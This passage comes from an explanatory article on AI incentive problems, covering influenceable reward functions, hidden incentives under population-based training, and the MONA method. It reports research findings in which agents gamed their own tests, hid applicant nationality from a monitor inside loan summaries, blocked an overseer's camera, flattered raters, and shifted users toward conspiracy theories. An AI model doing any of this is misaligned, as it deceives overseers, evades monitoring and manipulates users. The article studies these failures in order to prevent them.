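| She will drop out (ŷ = 0), so she gets tutoring | 85% | 0.85 | 0.15 |
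| She will graduate (ŷ = 1), so she gets none | 70% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Predicting success and withholding the tutoring minimises squared error, while providing the tutoring minimises the loss 1 − y. If the school minimised a weighted average of the two losses, it would provide tutoring only when squared error had less than about 21% of the weight.

Kim and Perdomo also show how to avoid training a new model for every loss. A predictor p(x, ŷ) estimates the chance of a good outcome for a person with features x under each possible prediction or decision ŷ. In the school example, it would return 85% and 70%, and the school could apply whatever loss it preferred. Kim and Perdomo call such a predictor a *performative omnipredictor* if the resulting decisions are nearly optimal for every loss in a given set, compared with a given class of decision rules. They prove that one exists even if the true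 probabilities are too complex to learn, and that a company can train one on data in which it assigned decisions at random. The method works only if a decision affects the person's outcome but not her features, so it does not cover loan applicants who adjust their records to suit a bank.

A better loss does not by itself rule out bad methods. With the loss 1 − y and any positive α, the drug company would always predict 100%, because this loss does not penalise false claims. At α = 0.3, this would raise the cure rate to 72%, compared with 62.3% under squared error. The company would have to decide separately how much deception it was willing to accept.

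Long-horizon optimisation also requires a standard for which outcomes are good. Nearly everyone agrees that recovery is better than illness, but a policy may change what people want, and they may then judge the result differently than they would have before.

### Whose preferences should judge the policy?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem by extending the Markov decision process so that the reward depends on the person's state of mind m, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Taking action a in state s gives reward R_m(s, a) and can change both s and m. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach.

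In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially values seeing them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values them at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original view. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to him in either state of mind. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at the first step and +100 at each later one, so it beats doing nothing over three or more steps. With an unlimited horizon and a discount factor γ, it is better whenever γ is above ½.

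The later ratings are sincere, so measuring Bob's satisfaction better would not reveal a mistake. The system's designer has to decide which version of Bob should judge the policy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to this question.

| Objective | Which preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | Changing people can pay if their new preferences give higher ratings |
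| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Any manipulation counts as good if the person approves in the end |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | It can prevent legitimate changes of mind, or make the person miserable later |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step without the system | The system cannot help people improve their preferences, and may still influence them |
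| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but only for policies that leave preferences to develop as they would without the system | It often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, for the next step only | Influence that pays immediately remains, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still lead the person away from it |
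| ParetoUD | All those the person could reach | If they disagree enough, only inaction qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues compare some of these objectives to existing methods. A recommender that maximises total engagement resembles real-time reward, because users click according to their preferences at the time. RLHF can resemble final reward, because people judge a reply after reading it. It can also resemble myopic reward, if each reply counts as one step. Both interpretations are consistent with the experiments in which chatbots learned to flatter the users who rated them.

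Real-time reward can even favour an action that the person dislikes in every state of mind. In one example, doing nothing earns 5 and influencing the person earns 0. Once influenced, the person rates everything higher, so doing nothing earns 25 and influencing them again earns 20. Both versions of the person prefer inaction by 5 points. But over ten steps, inaction earns only 50, while influencing the person at the first nine steps and then stopping earns 185. Carroll and colleagues argue that defending this result by saying the person is better off assumes that ratings can be compared across different states of mind, which philosophers dispute.

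Initial reward can still lead to harmful steering, though it seems safer because the system gets no credit for later preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. Under initial reward, the system would persuade him to become a poet and then keep him one against his wishes. For Bob, this objective works well if he starts with his original view, but it keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one.

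ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. In every reachable state of mind, the person must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing, and no other policy that meets this condition may be rated higher in one state of mind without being rated lower in another. In one of their examples, somebody cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both prefer either career to indecision, so the system may encourage either. In Bob's case, the system can only do nothing, because his original self objects to any conspiracy theories.

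Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer. They also assume the designer knows all possible preferences and how they change. A real company would have to estimate both.

### Longer horizons can add or remove influence

Shortening the horizon prevents the system from converting Bob, but it does not prevent every kind of influence. Carroll and colleagues say a system influences someone if the person's state of mind develops differently than it would have without the system. Some kinds of influence take many steps, so a longer horizon makes them possible and leaves more time to collect their benefits. But a longer horizon can also reveal costs. For example, a single-step objective would favour clickbait, even though clickbait loses people's trust over time. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

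In one of their examples, leaving a person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps, then a reward that starts at 9 and falls by 1 each step.

| Horizon in steps | Is influence possible? | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Leave the person alone |
| 2 to 5 | Yes | Leave the person alone |
| 6 to 15 | Yes | Influence the person |
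| 16 or more | Yes | Leave the person alone |

A company that found no incentive for influence at 5 steps or at 20 might wrongly conclude that there was none at 10.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for deterministic settings where a person has two possible sets of preferences and a change from one to the other is irreversible. If the average reward after the change can be higher than the best average without it, the best policy under real-time reward always changes the person's preferences when the horizon is long enough.

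### Far-sighted behaviour from myopic training

A company that wants a system to optimise over a short horizon also has to check that it does. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, Krueger and colleagues found that an outer search over many learners could produce far-sighted behaviour even when each learner had γ = 0. They call an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as if it did not exist, and *revealed* if the learner would act on it given enough capacity and training. Adding the outer search reveals the incentive without changing the rewards.

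They found the same effect in a supervised-learning test. A model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them adds 0.25 to the expected squared error now and makes the other perfectly predictable in the next round. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. When the researchers added population-based training as the outer search, large populations often did.

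As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried *context swapping*. They trained several learners in separate copies of the environment and moved each learner to another copy at every step. If a learner sacrificed its own score to improve the next round, the benefit went to whichever learner arrived next, so the outer search was less likely to select the one that made the sacrifice. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without the outer search. The main exceptions were runs with small populations and very frequent selection, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

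The remedy did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender. There, seeing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike the articles at the top visit less often. The researchers ran 20 trials with and without population-based training, which selected learners for the accuracy of their predictions. With it, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, population-based training caused larger shifts only when accuracy was above 60%. The researchers had built the possibility of such shifts into the simulation, so the experiment shows that the training method can amplify them, not that news sites work this way.

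Many companies run an outer loop of a more ordinary kind, because they repeatedly retrain a model that predicts a long-term measure. Carroll and colleagues show that this can amount to reinforcement learning even if the system always picks the item with the highest prediction. Let Q̂(s, a) be the predicted long-term measure, such as the total watch time in a session, after action a in state s. In each cycle, the company

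1. fits Q̂ to records of what followed each action under the current policy, and
2. deploys the policy that picks the action with the highest Q̂.

Fitting Q̂ is *policy evaluation*, because it estimates how well each action turns out if the current policy continues afterwards. Picking the action with the highest estimate is *policy improvement*. Repeating the two steps is *policy iteration*, a standard algorithm that converges to the best long-run policy if the estimates are accurate enough.

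Bob's example shows how this could happen. Suppose many users resemble him, γ is 0.9, and the platform at first shows conspiracy theories only in occasional random trials. Doing nothing always has a predicted total of 0. The table gives the predicted total for showing conspiracy theories.

| | Users with their original views | Users who are already conspiracy theorists |
|---|---|---|
| First model | −100 | +100 |
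| Second model | +800 | +1,000 |

The first model's predictions assume that the platform will go back to doing nothing afterwards, so the model recommends conspiracy theories only to users who already like them. A new conspiracy theorist now gets a steady supply of content that he rates highly. When the company retrains on the new records, the predicted total for converting a user therefore rises from −100 to +800, and the second model recommends conspiracy theories to everybody. No step involves explicit planning, and the company might describe its system as choosing the best item for each user.

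Far-sighted optimisation can also improve the result. In the trust example, the same two steps would lead the platform to sober content. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the effective horizon of such a system is the longest horizon among the measures it predicts. On this view, Taobao's seven-day measure gives its ranking an effective horizon of about a week. They also say that real systems may fall short of the theory because long-term effects are hard to estimate, the environment keeps changing, and platforms often filter or reorder the results to add variety.

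### Rewarding each step on its own

A company may want a system that plans ahead without learning to exploit people's later reactions. *MONA*, the overseer-based method mentioned at the start, is one way to do this. It comes from researchers at Google DeepMind, and its name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action a that maximises

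r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the later rewards. MONA replaces the later rewards with an approval score A:

r(s, a) + A(s, a).

In each step of training,

1. the agent takes an action,
2. the overseer estimates how much the action improves the agent's prospects, without seeing what actually follows, and
3. the algorithm uses the immediate reward plus this estimate to train that action alone.

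Under MONA, later rewards never affect the training of earlier actions. The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward for an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps to work. The researchers prove that an ordinary agent can have an incentive to control all later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent's incentive covers only the current step.

They compared the two methods in three environments. In the first two, the agents were versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, and each task had two steps.

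| Environment | What ordinary reinforcement learning produced | What MONA produced |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program | Tests that were correct but too easy, and programs that passed them without solving the task | Lower scores on the agent's own tests, but better programs |
| The agent summarises a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary | Summaries that secretly encoded nationality | Decisions about as good as possible without nationality |
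| The agent pushes a box into a hole while a camera watches, in a small grid world | The agent blocked the camera with one box so that it could score with two | The agent scored with one box, as intended |

In the loan environment, the researchers made the correct decision match the applicant's nationality every time but their cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent soon avoided nearly all penalties but still scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. In one example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally but expressed more doubts about an English applicant's identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, while MONA's did not.

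The two methods received the same rewards for each step in the language-model tasks, so MONA did not have a better overseer. The approval was also quite crude. For the programs, it was based on whether each test was valid and correct, but not on whether the tests covered the whole problem.

The method works only if approval does not depend on what happens next. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent then learned to write summaries whose tone conveyed the applicant's nationality to the copy, and the cheating returned. This result is a reason for caution about the hindsight ratings that Liang and colleagues propose, which could reward a chatbot for reaching outcomes by means the rater may not notice.

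### The cost of relying on an overseer

MONA should get less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning because it does not maximise total reward. This does no harm if the extra reward came from cheating, but people do not understand some good strategies. The researchers' example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it, and a rule like MONA's would make such moves hard to learn.

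A company can accept more risk for better performance by counting the actual rewards from the next few steps and using approval only for what comes after. In the grid world, a single step was enough for the intended behaviour when the overseer's approval was accurate. When approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task reliably, but the agent blocked the camera if the horizon was too long. In early 2025, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, preferring better monitoring. They intended it for later systems whose plans people could no longer check.

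One objection is that MONA only moves the problem to the overseer, who has to judge the long-run effects of each action, and people are often bad at this. The agent also still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step. MONA would not stop a chatbot from flattering the person rating it, for example, because it can do so in a single reply.

The researchers accept that MONA cannot prevent single-step cheating. They argue that a single action is usually easier to judge than a long strategy, if the designer makes the steps small enough. The overseer also only has to recognise that a proposed action is useful, not invent the plan. If the approval is wrong, the agent may do something foolish, but training does not push it towards complicated strategies whose benefits no overseer can see.

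How much protection this gives depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. The most cautious method is to approve only actions that would help the overseer finish the task alone, but this also limits the agent most. A prediction market would draw on more expertise, but the traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary, correctly predict a high reward and approve the summary. At the other extreme, an overseer who plays out the whole task and scores the result recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

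The reply is weaker when the agent can change what people want. The overseer's preferences then act much like the privileged reward in Carroll and colleagues' table, because the designer has chosen whose judgement counts. MONA also removes only the training incentive for multi-step cheating, so a model that already has goals from earlier training might still pursue them.

### Accidental and pursued side effects

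The main concern about myopia is harm that nobody looked for, such as the trust a platform loses through sensational stories. With a long horizon, the harm itself may raise the score, so that more training produces more of it. This harm can also be harder to detect. In the loan experiment, the monitor found almost nothing because the agent had learned to use nationality without mentioning it. A myopic policy gains nothing from concealing its later effects, so a company that measures them is more likely to see them.

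But unintended changes to people's preferences can do as much damage as deliberate ones. Krueger and colleagues note that a system with no incentive to change preferences does not necessarily have an incentive to preserve them. Carroll and colleagues therefore count accidental changes as influence too. A myopic system can also learn deliberate manipulation, such as clickbait and flattery, because these are rewarded within a single step.

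Optimising over a longer horizon discourages a system from causing harm that later lowers its reward, but encourages harm that later raises it. For example, a platform has a reason to keep its readers' trust, because it eventually earns less from readers who lose it. But a system also has a reason to turn a user into a conspiracy theorist if the user would then give it better ratings.
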